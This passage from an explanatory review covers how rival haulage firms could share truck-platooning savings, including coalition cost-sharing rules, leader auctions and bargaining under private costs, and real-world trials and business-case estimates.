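Real carriers have several trucks each, with different routes and delivery times, so finding the value of a coalition requires solving a planning problem. In *Coalition formation and cost sharing for truck platooning*, Bouchery, Hezarkhani and Stauffer (2022) work out which trucks should platoon together when operators plan in advance, and then how the operators should share the costs. They conclude that operators must compromise between a cost-sharing rule that always yields an answer, one that nobody gains by leaving, and one that a computer can calculate in reasonable time. Their proposed rules are meant to balance these aims, and they report that the rules perform very well on stability in practice. They illustrate their approach with a case based on the Port of Rotterdam.

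Chen, Wang and Meng (2023), in *Cost allocation of cooperative autonomous truck platooning*, address the possibility that no way of dividing the costs is stable. The carriers weigh the fuel saved by platooning against the cost of departing from their schedules. An alliance should meet two conditions: the carriers' payments cover the whole cost, and no group of carriers would do better in a smaller alliance. When no division meets both conditions, Chen and colleagues look for the division that violates them least.

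The owners of the three trucks at the depot can keep the budget balanced and accept that some pair could gain €7 by leaving. Alternatively, someone outside the group, such as a port that wants fewer trucks idling at its gates, can add €10.50, half of what the platoon saves. Each truck then gets €10.50, including the one that drives alone, and no pair can do better by leaving.

Twenty carriers can form more than a million coalitions, too many to plan routes for one by one. Chen and colleagues use row generation, which first finds the best division under the conditions for a few coalitions. It then searches for a coalition that would still gain by leaving, adds that coalition's condition and repeats until it finds none. This solved cases with up to 100 transport requests and 20 carriers within two hours, which is fast enough to plan the next day's trips but probably too slow for trucks that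 meet on the road. The cost of changing schedules had a large effect on how well the best division performed.

The core can also be empty without a size limit. *Freight consolidation through carrier collaboration* (Mercurio, Schlicher and colleagues, 2024) studies carriers that move goods between each other's trucks. In one example, three carriers pay 33, 45 and 48 when they work separately, or 126 in total, but only 110 when all three cooperate. Carriers 1 and 2 could manage together for 68, so they will stay only if carrier 3 pays at least 42. By the same reasoning, carrier 2 must pay at least 44 and carrier 1 at least 25. These minimum payments add up to 111, so any division of the 110 gives some pair a reason to leave.

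The instability comes from the fixed cost of setting up a transfer between two carriers, such as the cost of a secure data link, which they pay however little they move. Mercurio and colleagues prove that a stable division always exists without fixed costs, and their numerical experiments suggest that one usually exists with them too. The shortfall in the example is also tiny. If the carriers spread it evenly, a pair could gain at most a third of a unit by leaving, and even a slight cost of switching partners would outweigh that. An empty core, where no division is stable, therefore matters most when the possible gain from leaving is large compared with the cost of leaving.

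### Swapping places without leaving

When a division of the savings is in the core, no owner or group of owners gains by leaving the platoon, but an owner may still have good reason to try for a better position within it. For the two rival trucks that save €9 together, any transfer of €1 to €10 from the follower to the leader gives a division in the core, but only a transfer of €5.50 removes the reason to swap positions.

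A platoon is behaviourally stable if no truck would gain by leaving it or changing places within it. Sun and Yin (2021), in *An auction mechanism for platoon leader determination in single-brand cooperative vehicle platooning*, trace this idea to their 2019 work. In the 2019 scheme, a central controller found the set of platoons with the largest total benefit, then gave each truck a share in proportion to its contribution.

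Swapping positions can be easier to start than splitting the group. Six trucks that want to drop a seventh must first agree on how to divide the savings, whereas a leader that wants to follow can slow down and let the others pass. The platoon then has to re-form, which wastes part of the savings and disturbs nearby traffic. If a diesel truck ends up in front of a mixed platoon, the group also loses the advantage of having a cheaper truck lead.

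The substitute that Bai and colleagues propose for the seven trucks fails this wider test. The electric truck behind earns €1.74 less than the one in front, so its owner would rather lead. Paying both electric trucks €14.40 makes their pay the same whichever of them leads, so the owner no longer has that reason to switch places.

Equal pay within a type is enough only if every following position saves the same amount, but in the track tests at a 4-metre gap the middle truck saved much more than the last one. If both paid the leader the same, the owner of the last truck would want the middle place, so followers' payments have to differ too. Sun and Yin account for this by letting the total saving depend on the order of the trucks, but they warn that the core may then be empty.

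## How can pay be set when each truck decides for itself and may hide its costs?

The methods in the last two sections assume that someone works out every truck's share and assigns the trucks to platoons. On the road, however, each owner decides whether to wait for a platoon, which one to join and whether to lead it. A payment rule that the owners agree on beforehand can influence these decisions, but it relies on figures for what leading and following are worth, which an owner may misstate. This section starts with trucks whose costs everyone knows.

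### Four rules for trucks at one depot

*Game Theoretic Models for Profit-Sharing in Multi-fleet Platoons* (Johansson and Mårtensson, 2019) studies trucks that start from the same place, such as a ferry terminal, and drive to the same destination. Each truck has a planned departure time and can leave later to join others, but every minute of delay costs it money. Trucks that leave at the same time form a platoon. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no truck would gain by changing only its own departure time. The paper compares four rules for sharing the profit from platooning.

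**Equalising payments.** The firms agree on standard values for following, F, and for leading, L. A lottery picks the leader, and in a platoon of n trucks each follower pays it

payment = (F − L) / n

If following saves 105 Swedish kronor (SEK) and leading saves nothing, each of the four followers in a five-truck platoon pays the leader 21 SEK, leaving every truck with a gain of 84 SEK. The firms use standard values for these savings, so none has to reveal its actual savings. They also have little reason to argue over the standard, because each truck is equally likely to lead, so its payments as a follower and its receipts as a leader cancel out over many trips.

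The lottery wastes some savings when the trucks differ. In the earlier platoon of two electric and three diesel trucks, the lottery would put a diesel truck in front three times out of five, which lowers the average saving from €77.40 to €73.44.

Trucks can keep scores instead of paying each other. A truck gains points when it leads and loses points when it follows. The truck with the lowest score leads the platoon.

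In a **market**, some trucks offer to lead at their planned departure time, and each sets a price. The others choose a leader to follow or drive alone.

Under **full cooperation**, the trucks choose departure times that maximise their total savings minus their total cost of delay, as if one company owned them all. This is the benchmark for the other rules.

### How the rules performed

In the simulation, the trucks drive 200 km and a follower saves 10% of its fuel, worth 105 SEK. Their planned departures are spread randomly over half an hour. A truck can wait up to ten minutes, and each minute costs it 10 SEK. Johansson and Mårtensson ran each rule 50 times for every number of trucks from 1 to 29.

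Full cooperation gave the highest average profit, as expected, and equalising payments came close. Scores gave less profit and the market less still, but even the market beat a baseline in which trucks platooned only when their planned departure times happened to match.

The small gap between equalising payments and full cooperation comes from benefits that a truck creates for others. Suppose a truck considers waiting for a platoon of four. If it joins, the group saves another 105 SEK, but the truck receives only 84 SEK and the other four share the remaining 21 SEK. It will therefore wait at most eight minutes, although the group would gain even if it waited ten.

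The market did poorly because followers spread out among leaders who were leaving at nearly the same time. For example, suppose two leaders depart one minute apart with two followers each. Their platoons save 420 SEK in total. If the earlier three trucks waited a minute and all six drove together, they would save 525 SEK, though the delay would cost 30 SEK. But in this market, trucks that sell the front position always leave on time, so the two platoons never merge. The leaders could also choose from only four prices (21, 42, 63 or 84 SEK). A market in which leaders could wait for each other might do better.

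The result for scores depends heavily on Johansson and Mårtensson's assumption that a truck values a point at a quarter of what it saves by following, or about 26 SEK. The leader of five trucks earns 0.8 points, worth 21 SEK, but would need 84 SEK to be as well off as under equalising payments. Trucks with low scores know that they will have to lead, so they have little reason to wait for others. If a point were worth 105 SEK, the leader would be as well off with scores as with the payments. The method therefore depends on whether owners trust that leading now will earn them a chance to follow later.

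With more than eight trucks, scores produced a higher percentage of followers but lower profits than equalising payments or full cooperation. The trucks formed fewer, longer platoons and spent more time waiting for them. The percentage of followers is therefore a poor way to judge a payment rule.

Equal sharing also guarantees that the trucks eventually settle on departure times that none of them wants to change. *Multi-Fleet Platoon Matching* (Johansson, Nekouei and colleagues, 2018) proves this for trucks that start together but have different destinations. The proof constructs a single number for the whole group. Whenever a truck switches to a better departure time, this number rises by exactly as much as that truck gains. There are only finitely many combinations of departure times, so the number cannot rise for ever and the switching must stop. In simulations with ten trucks, self-interested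 trucks usually saved less fuel in total than cooperating ones. They saved slightly more when the preferred departure times were close together, but this does not mean they were better off, because cooperation aims at total benefit after the cost of rescheduling, not at fuel savings alone.

### An auction for the front position

All these rules use figures that the owners share, but only the driver knows how much relief from leading is worth to them. An auction is the usual way to get such information. Bai and colleagues include a simple auction among the rules they compare, but each follower's bid is a fixed fraction of a saving that everyone knows, so nobody can bid falsely.

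In Sun and Yin's leader auction, drivers can bid falsely. All m trucks are the same model and share the fuel savings equally, so they differ only in θ, the value each driver places on not having to lead. The group gains most when the driver with the lowest θ leads. Each driver declares a θ, the lowest bidder leads, and the followers pay the leader.

Sun and Yin want the auction to be efficient, meaning that the driver with the lowest θ leads. They also want it to meet the first section's three conditions for a payment scheme: individual rationality, budget balance and incentive compatibility. They use a strict form of incentive compatibility, in which no driver gains by misstating θ, whatever the others' values are. They prove that no auction can meet all four conditions. The reasoning is simplest with two trucks, A and B.

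1. When A leads, its own bid cannot affect what it receives, or A would bid whatever earned it the most. B's bid cannot affect what B pays either, or B would bid whatever cost it the least. But A receives exactly what B pays, so the price cannot depend on either bid. It is some fixed amount p. By the same reasoning, the price when B leads is a fixed amount q.
2. A gets p if it leads and θ(A) − q if it follows. It therefore prefers to lead whenever θ(A) is less than p + q.
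3. Efficiency requires A to lead whenever θ(A) is less than θ(B). So p + q would have to equal θ(B), whatever B's value happens to be, which is impossible for a fixed amount.

Suppose both prices are €3. A driver then prefers to lead if it values relief at less than €6. Two drivers who value relief at €2 and €5 both want to lead, while two who value it at €7 and €9 both want to follow. This argument doesn't depend on individual rationality, so the other three conditions conflict even without it.

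For larger platoons, Sun and Yin work out which prices would give nobody a reason to swap places. Each follower pays p, so the leader collects (m − 1)p. The leader is content if this is at least the θ(1) − p it would get by following. The follower with the next-lowest value is content if its θ(2) − p is at least the (m − 1)p it would get by leading. Together these give

θ(1)/m ≤ p ≤ θ(2)/m

A price in this range makes the platoon behaviourally stable, but the range depends on what the drivers declare. The leader gains by overstating its value if its own bid sets the price, and the driver with the next-lowest bid gains by understating its value if that bid sets the price.

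### Setting the price from the lowest bid

Sun and Yin propose to set p at the lowest bid divided by m. Suppose four drivers value relief at €2, €5, €6 and €8. If they bid truthfully, the €2 driver leads and each of the others pays 50 cents. The leader earns €1.50, and the followers end up with €4.50, €5.50 and €7.50 after the payment. (Fuel savings are the same for everyone and do not affect the comparison.)

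The three followers have no reason to lie. To take the lead, the €5 driver would have to bid less than €2, and would then earn less than €1.50. But the €2 driver can raise the price by bidding more. A bid just under €5 makes each follower pay almost €1.25 and earns the leader almost €3.75, so the temptation to lie is worth up to €2.25. In general, the most that any driver can gain by lying is

ε = (m − 1)/m · [θ(2) − θ(1)]

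Sun and Yin call the auction approximately truthful for this reason, though €2.25 is more than the leader earns by reporting honestly. The approximation is good only if the two lowest values are close. If values are spread evenly over a €10 range, the temptation averages €1.67 with two trucks, €1.50 with four and €0.82 with ten.

Overbidding is also risky. If the €2 driver bids more than €5, the €5 driver becomes the leader and the €2 driver has to follow, gaining 75 cents instead of €1.50. The group loses €3 of relief because the driver who values relief more is leading. To gain the full €2.25, the €2 driver would need to know almost exactly how much the next driver values relief.

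Drivers who know only the likely range of each other's values will exaggerate less. Sun and Yin thought it very likely that bidding would not settle into an equilibrium in this case. But one exists at least when values are spread evenly up to some maximum H. Each driver's best bid is then

bid = θ + (H − θ)/(m + 1)

With H = €10 and possible values starting from zero, the four drivers bid €3.60, €6.00, €6.80 and €8.40. All of them exaggerate, but their order stays the same, so the right driver still leads. Each follower pays 90 cents instead of 50. Lying moves some money to the leader without making the platoon less efficient.

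The auction is simple enough for trucks to run by radio on the road and repeat whenever one joins or leaves. When two platoons merge, only their leaders have to bid. But Sun and Yin assume that every truck bids for itself. If one firm employed both the €2 and the €5 drivers, it could bid just under €6 for one and more for the other. The other firms' drivers would then pay almost €1.50 each instead of 50 cents.

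### Giving up a condition

Sun and Yin consider three other ways to set the price. The table shows how each would affect the same four drivers if they all bid truthfully.

| Price rule | Each follower pays | Leader receives | Who can gain by lying | Cost to the group or an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bid | €0.50 | €1.50 | Leader, up to €2.25 | None |
| Second-lowest bid | €1.25 | €3.75 | Each follower, up to €0.75 | None |
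| Second-lowest bid, and that bidder must leave | €1.67 | €3.33 | The driver who has to leave | One truck's relief and fuel savings |
| Lowest bid for followers, second-lowest for the leader | €0.50 | €3.75 | Nobody | Outsider pays €2.25 |

If the second-lowest bid sets the price, the leader gains nothing by lying, but any follower can lower the price by bidding just above €2. The follower gains at most 75 cents this way, and if it misjudges and bids below €2, it has to lead and loses at least €2.25. If the lowest bid sets the price, the leader can gain €2.25 by lying and risks only 75 cents. The second-lowest bid therefore seems the safer basis for the price when drivers can guess each other's values roughly but not exactly.

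The third rule removes the driver whose bid sets the price. Sun and Yin adapt this idea from markets with many buyers and sellers, where losing one trade hardly matters, but they reject it for platoons because losing one truck out of four matters a lot. They describe the rule as truthful, but the €5 driver in this example gains by lying. If that driver bids honestly, the rule removes the driver, who gets nothing. If the driver bids €7, the rule removes the €6 driver instead, the price rises to €2, and the €5 driver follows with a gain of €3.

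Under the last rule, no driver gains by lying, because a driver's bid affects only whether it leads. But the followers pay €1.50 in total and the leader receives €3.75, so someone outside the platoon has to pay the other €2.25. The leader could gain the same amount by lying when the lowest bid sets the price. A road authority that wants more platoons might cover the €2.25, but rival firms cannot do so on their own.

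### Posted prices

A fixed price would avoid bids. In the version Sun and Yin analyse, two trucks see the same price and each says whether it would pay it to follow. If only one is willing, it follows and the other leads. If both are willing, a lottery decides which one follows.

Suppose the price is €3 and platooning also saves each truck €1 of fuel. The outcome then depends on where the drivers' values happen to fall:

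- Drivers with values of €1 and €1.50 both refuse to follow, so they do not platoon, although together they would have gained €3.50.
- Drivers with values of €3 and €5 would both accept following, but each would rather lead and collect €3. Each may pretend to be unwilling in the hope that the other gives in, and the wrong one may end up in front.
- Drivers with values of €5 and €7 sort themselves correctly, because the €5 driver prefers to lead and the €7 driver prefers to follow.
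- Drivers with values of €7 and €9 both want to follow, and the lottery puts the wrong one in front half the time.

So a posted price works well only if it falls between half of one driver's value and half of the other's, or if one driver would lose by following at that price and the other would gain. With values of €1 and €5, for example, the €1 driver refuses to follow and the €5 driver accepts. Sun and Yin conclude that the lowest-bid auction is more practical. A firm that knew the usual range of values could choose a better price, but that price would still be wrong for some pairs.

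### Trucks that never turn up

An auction can divide gains only among trucks that have already met. A truck may have to wait or make a detour to reach a meeting point before it knows whether any others will come. *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether an operator can encourage trucks to join by choosing what to tell them. Only the operator knows how much of the shared route is clear enough for close driving. It commits in advance to a rule for turning this knowledge into a public message. Each truck then weighs its expected saving against its own private cost of joining.

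In the main example, no trucks join if the operator says nothing. If it reveals exactly how much of the route is usable, 5.15% join, and under the best two-message rule, 8.74% do. Vague messages can work better because they group middling days with good ones. A truck that hears "favourable" joins if such days are good enough on average, but with full information it would stay away on the middling days. In a second version, the trucks have the same joining cost but each has its own imperfect view of the road. There, 39.27% join under full disclosure and 51.83% under the best two-message rule.

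More participation did not make the trucks better off. In the second version, the average gain per truck fell from 8.7 to 7.6 US cents when the operator switched from full disclosure to the rule that attracted the most trucks. The percentages also assume that each truck is optimistic about whether the others will join. If each expects the others to stay away, none will bear the cost of joining, and nothing the operator tells them about the road can change this. Promising to refund trucks that find no partner might change it, but Li and Chen leave payments out of their model, and a truck could overstate the cost it wants refunded.

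### Bargaining in pairs

The leader auction covers only trucks of the same model. In their paper on decentralised platooning, Sun and Yin let different kinds of vehicle form platoons by negotiating in pairs, where each party is a single vehicle or an existing platoon. Both parties name a price, the lower bidder leads, and the follower pays the average of the two bids.

Suppose truck A values following €4 more than leading, and truck B values it €10 more. If the follower pays the leader between €2 and €5, A would rather lead and B would rather follow. But if each knows the other's figures, the bidding never settles. A wants a high price, so it bids as close below B's bid as it can, while B wants a low price and bids as close above A's as it can. They avoid equal bids because a tie would leave their positions to chance. Sun and Yin prove that an equilibrium exists only if both trucks place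 the same value on following rather than leading.

As a substitute, they use the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that the mathematician John Nash developed for dividing the gains from an agreement. It picks the price that maximises the product of what the two sides gain, here compared with swapping places at the same price:

p = ¼ · [(A's value of following − A's value of leading) + (B's value of following − B's value of leading)]

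For A and B, the payment is (4 + 10)/4 = €3.50, and each is €3 better off than if they swapped roles. For the two identical trucks at the start of this reference, where following was worth €10 and leading cost €1, the payment is still €5.50.

The formula relies on honest figures. If A claims that following is worth €8 more to it than leading, when the true figure is €4, the price rises to €4.50. Each euro of exaggeration earns A 25 cents, as long as A's claim stays below B's.

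Bidding works better when the trucks do not know each other's values. Sun and Yin assume that each driver knows only that the other's value of relief lies somewhere in a range, with every value equally likely. For identical engines, and leaving out fuel, their formula for a range of €0 to €12 comes to

bid = θ/3 + €1

A driver who values relief at €3 bids €2, and one who values it at €9 bids €4. The first leads and receives €3. The drivers would be indifferent between leading and following at prices of €1.50 and €4.50 respectively, so the first overbids and the second underbids. The driver who values relief less still leads, so the outcome is efficient.

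Private information does limited harm even when the trucks have different engines, although the wrong truck sometimes leads. Suppose that following instead of leading saves truck A €4 more in fuel than it saves truck B. A should then follow unless B's driver values relief at least €4 more than A's driver does. In the bidding, however, B wins the following position when its driver's value is €3 higher. If the difference is between €3 and €4, B follows when A should, and the pair loses up to €1.

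### Choosing a partner

A truck near several others would rather pick the best partner than bargain with whichever it meets. Trucks can then keep switching partners endlessly, as with the three trucks at the depot in the last section. Sun and Yin prevent this by requiring every pair to split its total gain equally. Each truck then ranks possible partners by the total gain they would produce together. The two trucks with the highest total are each other's first choice, so they pair up. The process then repeats among the remaining trucks.

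At the depot, this rule would stop truck C from offering B more than half, so A and B would stay paired. If the trucks could ignore the rule and compete on price, they would start switching partners again.

Stable pairs do not always produce the most in total. In an example from Sun and Yin, four trucks can form pairs worth 12 and 8, or pairs worth 10 and 11. The second arrangement is worth 21 instead of 20, but two of its trucks would leave their partners to form the pair worth 12, because each would get 6.

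Sun and Yin compared both methods with a central plan that arranges all the vehicles at once. They simulated 7 to 25 vehicles of three types, with at most seven in a platoon.

| Method | Share of the central plan's benefit, fuel savings only | Share with driver relief included | Longest average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining or bidding with random neighbours | 51.8% | 58.8% | under 0.2 seconds |
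| Choosing partners, all vehicles in contact | 68.2% | 72.1% | under 0.6 seconds |
| Central plan | 100% | 100% | 5 minutes (fuel only), 38 minutes (with relief) |

Most of the lost benefit has little to do with lying. Vehicles join in pairs, and existing platoons do not split up to form better ones. Vehicles that bargain with random neighbours also keep their existing order and the leader's speed, while the central plan chooses the best order and speed for everyone. The bidding vehicles reached a higher percentage than those that bargained with known values, even though they kept their value of relief private. This is not evidence that secrecy helps, because relief made up about half of the total benefit in that test and is easier to allocate well than fuel savings.

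The figures for choosing partners assume that trucks report their gains honestly, but an equal split gives them a reason to understate those gains. Suppose two trucks would gain €8 and €4 from a platoon, so the first pays the second €2 and each ends up with €6. If the first truck claims a gain of only €6, the total appears to be €10, the payment falls to €1, and the first truck ends up with €7 instead of €6. But it risks losing its partner to a truck that promises more. Sun and Yin leave matching with private information to later work.

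### The limit on bargaining with private costs

The conflict between efficiency and honesty also arises outside trucking. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider one seller and one buyer, neither of whom knows what the object is worth to the other. They prove that if both take part voluntarily and it is not certain in advance that the object is worth more to the buyer, no scheme can guarantee a trade in every case where it is, unless an outsider subsidizes it. The theorem covers every form of bargaining or auction.

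Suppose only one of two trucks has the equipment to lead. Leading costs it €6, and following is worth €10 to the other truck. The scheme can remove the follower's reason to lie by charging it the leader's declared cost, €6, which the follower cannot influence. It can remove the leader's reason to lie by paying the leader the value the follower declares, €10. Someone else then has to pay the €4 difference, which equals the two trucks' entire gain from platooning.

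This scheme makes honesty the best policy whatever the other side's value is. Myerson and Satterthwaite require only that honesty be best on average, but a subsidy is still needed. If the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10, the subsidy must average at least €1.67 per pair, which is again the whole average gain.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile platoons will not form. If the two trucks bid and split the difference, for example, then in one equilibrium the leader asks for more than its cost and the follower offers less than its value. They then agree only if the gain is at least €2.50. The theorem rules out achieving all of the possible gain, but this equilibrium still achieves about 84% of it.

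Identical trucks can avoid the limit because neither knows beforehand whether it will sell the front position or buy the place behind it. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) study partners who jointly own something that one of them will take over. They prove that the partner who values it most can always end up with it, without a subsidy, as long as no partner starts with too large a share. A partner who might either buy or sell gains less by exaggerating, since a high price helps it only if it sells. Two identical trucks are like partners with equal shares, which fits Sun and Yin's finding that bidding between them puts the right one in front.

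A truck that is already in front, or the only one able to lead, is more like a sole owner. It knows it will be the seller, so it has an incentive to overstate its cost. An AI agent that was the only one able to do the shared work would have the same incentive. Payment rules should therefore work best if the owners agree on them before anyone knows who will lead.

Economists have found other ways around the theorem. The conference version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that trade comes close to full efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers, and that it can be fully efficient when the likely gains are large and a third party covers any imbalance in the payments. A busy depot may have enough trucks for the first result to apply, but it doesn't apply to two trucks that meet on a motorway. The full paper, *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, shows that two parties can also trade efficiently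 if they are sufficiently averse to risk, because the original proof assumes that an extra euro is worth the same to them however much they already have. That assumption is probably close to true for a haulage firm bargaining over a few euros of diesel, so risk aversion may not help there.

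## Have rival haulage firms shared platooning savings in practice?

There seems to be no public record of one haulage firm paying another to lead a platoon, or of a contract providing for such a payment. Private deals may exist, but published accounts describe platoons within one fleet, demonstrations by truck makers, and plans. Firms do share transport savings in other settings, as the three Belgian traders did using an agreed price list.

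### Rival makes and single fleets

The European Union co-funded ENSEMBLE, a €25 million project from 2018 to 2022 to let trucks of different makes platoon together. TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021) reports that trucks from seven manufacturers drove in one platoon in Barcelona that September. The partners were truck makers, suppliers and research institutes, and their main product was a common radio protocol. The project also helped fund research on paying platoon leaders, but that research used only simulated trucks.

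In the system that ENSEMBLE demonstrated, trucks followed each other at a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 80 km/h. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, reports no improvement in fuel consumption, because trucks in ordinary traffic already drive about that close together. A leader would therefore have had almost no fuel savings to sell to followers.

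Peloton Technology, a Californian company, came closer to linking rival fleets. It developed a system for pairs of trucks and planned to match trucks from different fleets through the fleet-software firm Omnitracs. According to Fleet Owner's *It's here* (2017), the two companies promised clear calculations of the savings, but their announcement mentions no payment from follower to leader. Peloton charged a few cents per linked mile for its own service, according to SCDigest. The company shut down in 2021, according to SAE's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022).

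People in the industry had discussed paying the leader. Dan Murray of the American Transportation Research Institute, who worked with Peloton on a federally funded study, called equal benefit between fleets "the million-dollar question" in Fleet Owner's *Truck platooning should boost fuel economy, project finds* (2015). He named payments from the second truck to the first as one option. SARTRE, an earlier European project, had also proposed that followers pay. In *Leader Election in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Based Platooning*, Singh, Singh and Nandi (2018) object that this does not settle how much followers should pay, whether they would agree to it, or who would lead if they did not.

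The platoons that carried freight in 2025 ran for a single firm, so there were no savings to share between rivals. In April of that year, two linked trucks began running between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis for EASE Logistics, which calls itself the project's "host fleet partner". The driver in front controlled the speed and direction of both trucks, while a second driver sat in the rear truck, ready to take over. CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025) reports that by August the pair had platooned for more than 2,700 miles and made nearly 50 deliveries. The organisers planned to finish in May 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that by October 2026 EASE was also using two driverless, cabless electric trucks between its own sites in Ohio, but these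 drive singly, so there is no lead truck to pay.

The self-driving company Pony.ai has permits to run platoons on two expressways near Beijing, with a safety operator in the first truck and nobody in the trucks behind, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. Pony.ai runs its own freight services, so it too can put any truck in front without compensating a competitor.

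### Why few firms took it up

Platooning did not spread even inside large fleets, where one owner keeps the whole saving, so disagreement over payment was probably not the main obstacle. Most likely, the saving was too small.

After several years of tests, Daimler Trucks (2019) announced that platooning saved less than expected, even in perfect conditions. The savings shrank further whenever a platoon separated and the trucks had to accelerate to reconnect. The company saw "no business case" for platooning among American long-distance customers with new, highly aerodynamic trucks, and turned to driverless trucks instead. Daimler was judging the total saving, which owners can't increase by dividing it differently.

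Peloton's founder, Josh Switkes, disagreed. He said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Peloton CEO* (2019) that fuel results on public roads were better than the company had expected and that trucks on typical freight routes could platoon much of the time. Both companies had a product to promote, but a British public trial supports Daimler. According to Transport News, the trial's three trucks drove 12 to 24 metres apart and used only 0.5% less fuel than with adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a set gap. Transport Engineer's *No near-term case for UK truck convoys* explains that the platoon was broken up 46.5% of the time, largely to let traffic merge at junctions, and that catching up again used almost all of the fuel saved. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* estimates that the saving could reach 2.5 to 4.1% on a road network optimised for platooning.

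Whether such savings cover the cost of the equipment depends on how far a truck platoons. TNO, the Dutch research organisation that led ENSEMBLE, had earlier estimated the costs for three logistics firms, and the US Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning Business Case Study finds fuel savings alone offset annual costs* lists TNO's assumptions. TNO assumed that the equipment costs €2,000 per truck and lasts seven years, and that each truck also needs testing, driver training and a €150 yearly subscription to a matching service. It assumed a 10% fuel saving averaged over both trucks. The table applies TNO's other figures to lower savings too.

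| Yearly gain or loss per truck, fuel only | Peter Appel Transport (77,500 km platooned) | De Winter Logistics (44,000 km platooned) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% saving (TNO's assumption) | +€1,514 | +€584 |
| 4% saving (NACFE's estimate for real roads) | +€119 | −€208 |
| 0.5% saving (British trial) | −€695 | −€670 |

The 4% row is slightly pessimistic, because NACFE's estimate already allows for time outside a platoon, but it still shows how little room there was for error. Peter Appel would recover the €2,000 in about 13 months at a 10% saving, but would need almost five years at 4%. In Murray's study, small fleets wanted their money back within 10 months and larger fleets within 18 on average.

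Finding a partner is easier on busy roads. ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022) estimates that at least 15% of trucks already drive close enough behind another to use its system. But both trucks need the equipment, so if one truck in ten had it, and equipped trucks were spread evenly, only one in a hundred of these pairs could link up. Early buyers would therefore depend on their own fleets for partners, and a small fleet might have none.

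The lack of an agreed price could still have discouraged small firms from buying platooning equipment. A small firm that cannot platoon with others gets little use from the equipment, so it has less reason to buy it, which leaves fewer partners for everyone else. Bevly, Murray and colleagues (2015) report in *Heavy Truck Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* that some firms that carry their own goods were willing to platoon even with direct competitors. A good payment rule might have brought in more such firms, but the savings to divide would have been small.

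Legal limits also held platooning back, more clearly in Europe than in the United States. ENSEMBLE's partners designed a second system with gaps of about 0.3 to 1.2 seconds and no drivers in the following trucks, but European rules on following distances, driver alertness and rest times do not allow it. In the United States, Switkes said in 2019 that 18 states had approved platooning and that they carried most of the country's freight. Peloton closed two years later despite these approvals.

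ENSEMBLE's economic analysis found a direct business case for fleet owners only in the system with driverless followers, mainly because of driver costs. TNO's estimates support this. At its wage of €20 to €25 an hour, a driver costs roughly €75 to €94 for a 300 km trip at 80 km/h, while a follower in the earlier examples saves €21 of diesel. If rival firms ever form such platoons, only the lead truck's owner will still pay a driver, and the firms will have several times more money to divide than from fuel savings alone.

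### What a follower has to trust

At a gap of 12 metres, the following truck must brake automatically when the leader brakes. Peloton Technology's *For Drivers* says the company's system responded within a few hundredths of a second. The follower's owner therefore depends on a competitor's driver to watch the road, choose a safe speed and avoid braking unnecessarily.

Both owners also depend on what each truck reports about itself. Suppose two trucks drive at 85 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the rear truck starts to brake a tenth of a second after the front one. If the front truck slows at 6 m/s² and the rear truck at only 5 m/s², the rear truck needs 11.7 metres more to stop, nearly the whole gap. Putting the truck with weaker brakes in front avoids this, but only if both trucks report their loads and brake condition correctly. The safest order may also differ from the cheapest. In the earlier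 platoon of two electric and three diesel trucks, putting a diesel truck in front for safety would cost the group €6.60.

An attacker could also jam the trucks' radio messages, replay old ones or send false ones. The usual safeguard is a digital certificate, which a trusted authority issues to each truck like an identity card. The truck signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against the certificate to confirm which registered truck sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. A registered truck can still sign a false message, such as one that misstates its weight. The follower can use its own radar to check the leader's distance and speed, but not its load or brakes.

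Researchers have proposed reputation scores to address how well the leader drives. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which followers recommend leaders based on their performance, and trucks use these recommendations to choose one they trust. Their own proposal is an election in which the whole platoon agrees on the leader. A score gives a driver a reason to lead carefully if future partners will see it, but it doesn't help trucks judge a newcomer. The most trusted driver may also be the one who most dislikes leading, whereas Sun and Yin's auction is meant to select the driver who minds it least. A platoon could combine the two by accepting bids only from drivers above a minimum score.

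Singh and colleagues also propose replacing payments from followers with a rebate on the leader's next insurance premium, so rivals would not have to bill each other. But the insurer, an outsider, would cover the cost, and it would gain only if better leaders reduced claims by more than the rebates.

Trust matters more if nobody sits in the truck behind. In the system ENSEMBLE demonstrated, the following driver remains responsible for driving. ENSEMBLE also designed a version with a driver only in the lead truck. In that version, the lead driver's employer could face claims for a crash involving a competitor's truck and cargo, so the lead firm would want payment for this risk as well as for its fuel. It is hard to tell how much liability actually discouraged firms, because the evidence is mostly worries that fleet managers expressed before they had tried platooning.

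### A service that matches rivals and handles the money

A third party can collect routes that rival firms would not show each other, suggest when each truck should leave, and pass payments between the firms. Bai, Johansson and colleagues, in *A Pricing Rule for Third-Party Platoon Coordination Service Provider*, work out how such a service could charge. In a platoon of n trucks where each follower saves P and the leader saves nothing, the service keeps a fraction α of every follower's saving and divides the rest equally:

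each follower pays = αP + (1 − α)P/n

leader receives = (n − 1)(1 − α)P/n

In a platoon of five diesel trucks where each follower saves €21 and the service keeps 20% of the total savings, each follower pays €7.56 and has €13.44 left. The leader also receives €13.44, and the service keeps €16.80. Without the service's cut, the trucks would share the savings equally, as identical trucks do under the Shapley value.

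The simulation sent 100 to 500 trucks between 84 hubs on the Swedish road network. Each truck could wait at hubs for up to 10% of its travel time. A truck saved 57.5 SEK for each hour it followed another in a platoon, and each hour of waiting cost it 260 SEK. The combined gain of the trucks and the service was highest when the service was free, and it fell steadily as the service's cut rose. The service's own profit rose at first and then fell, because a high fee left fewer platoons to charge. When the service took all the savings, no truck waited, and platoons formed only when trucks happened to depart together.

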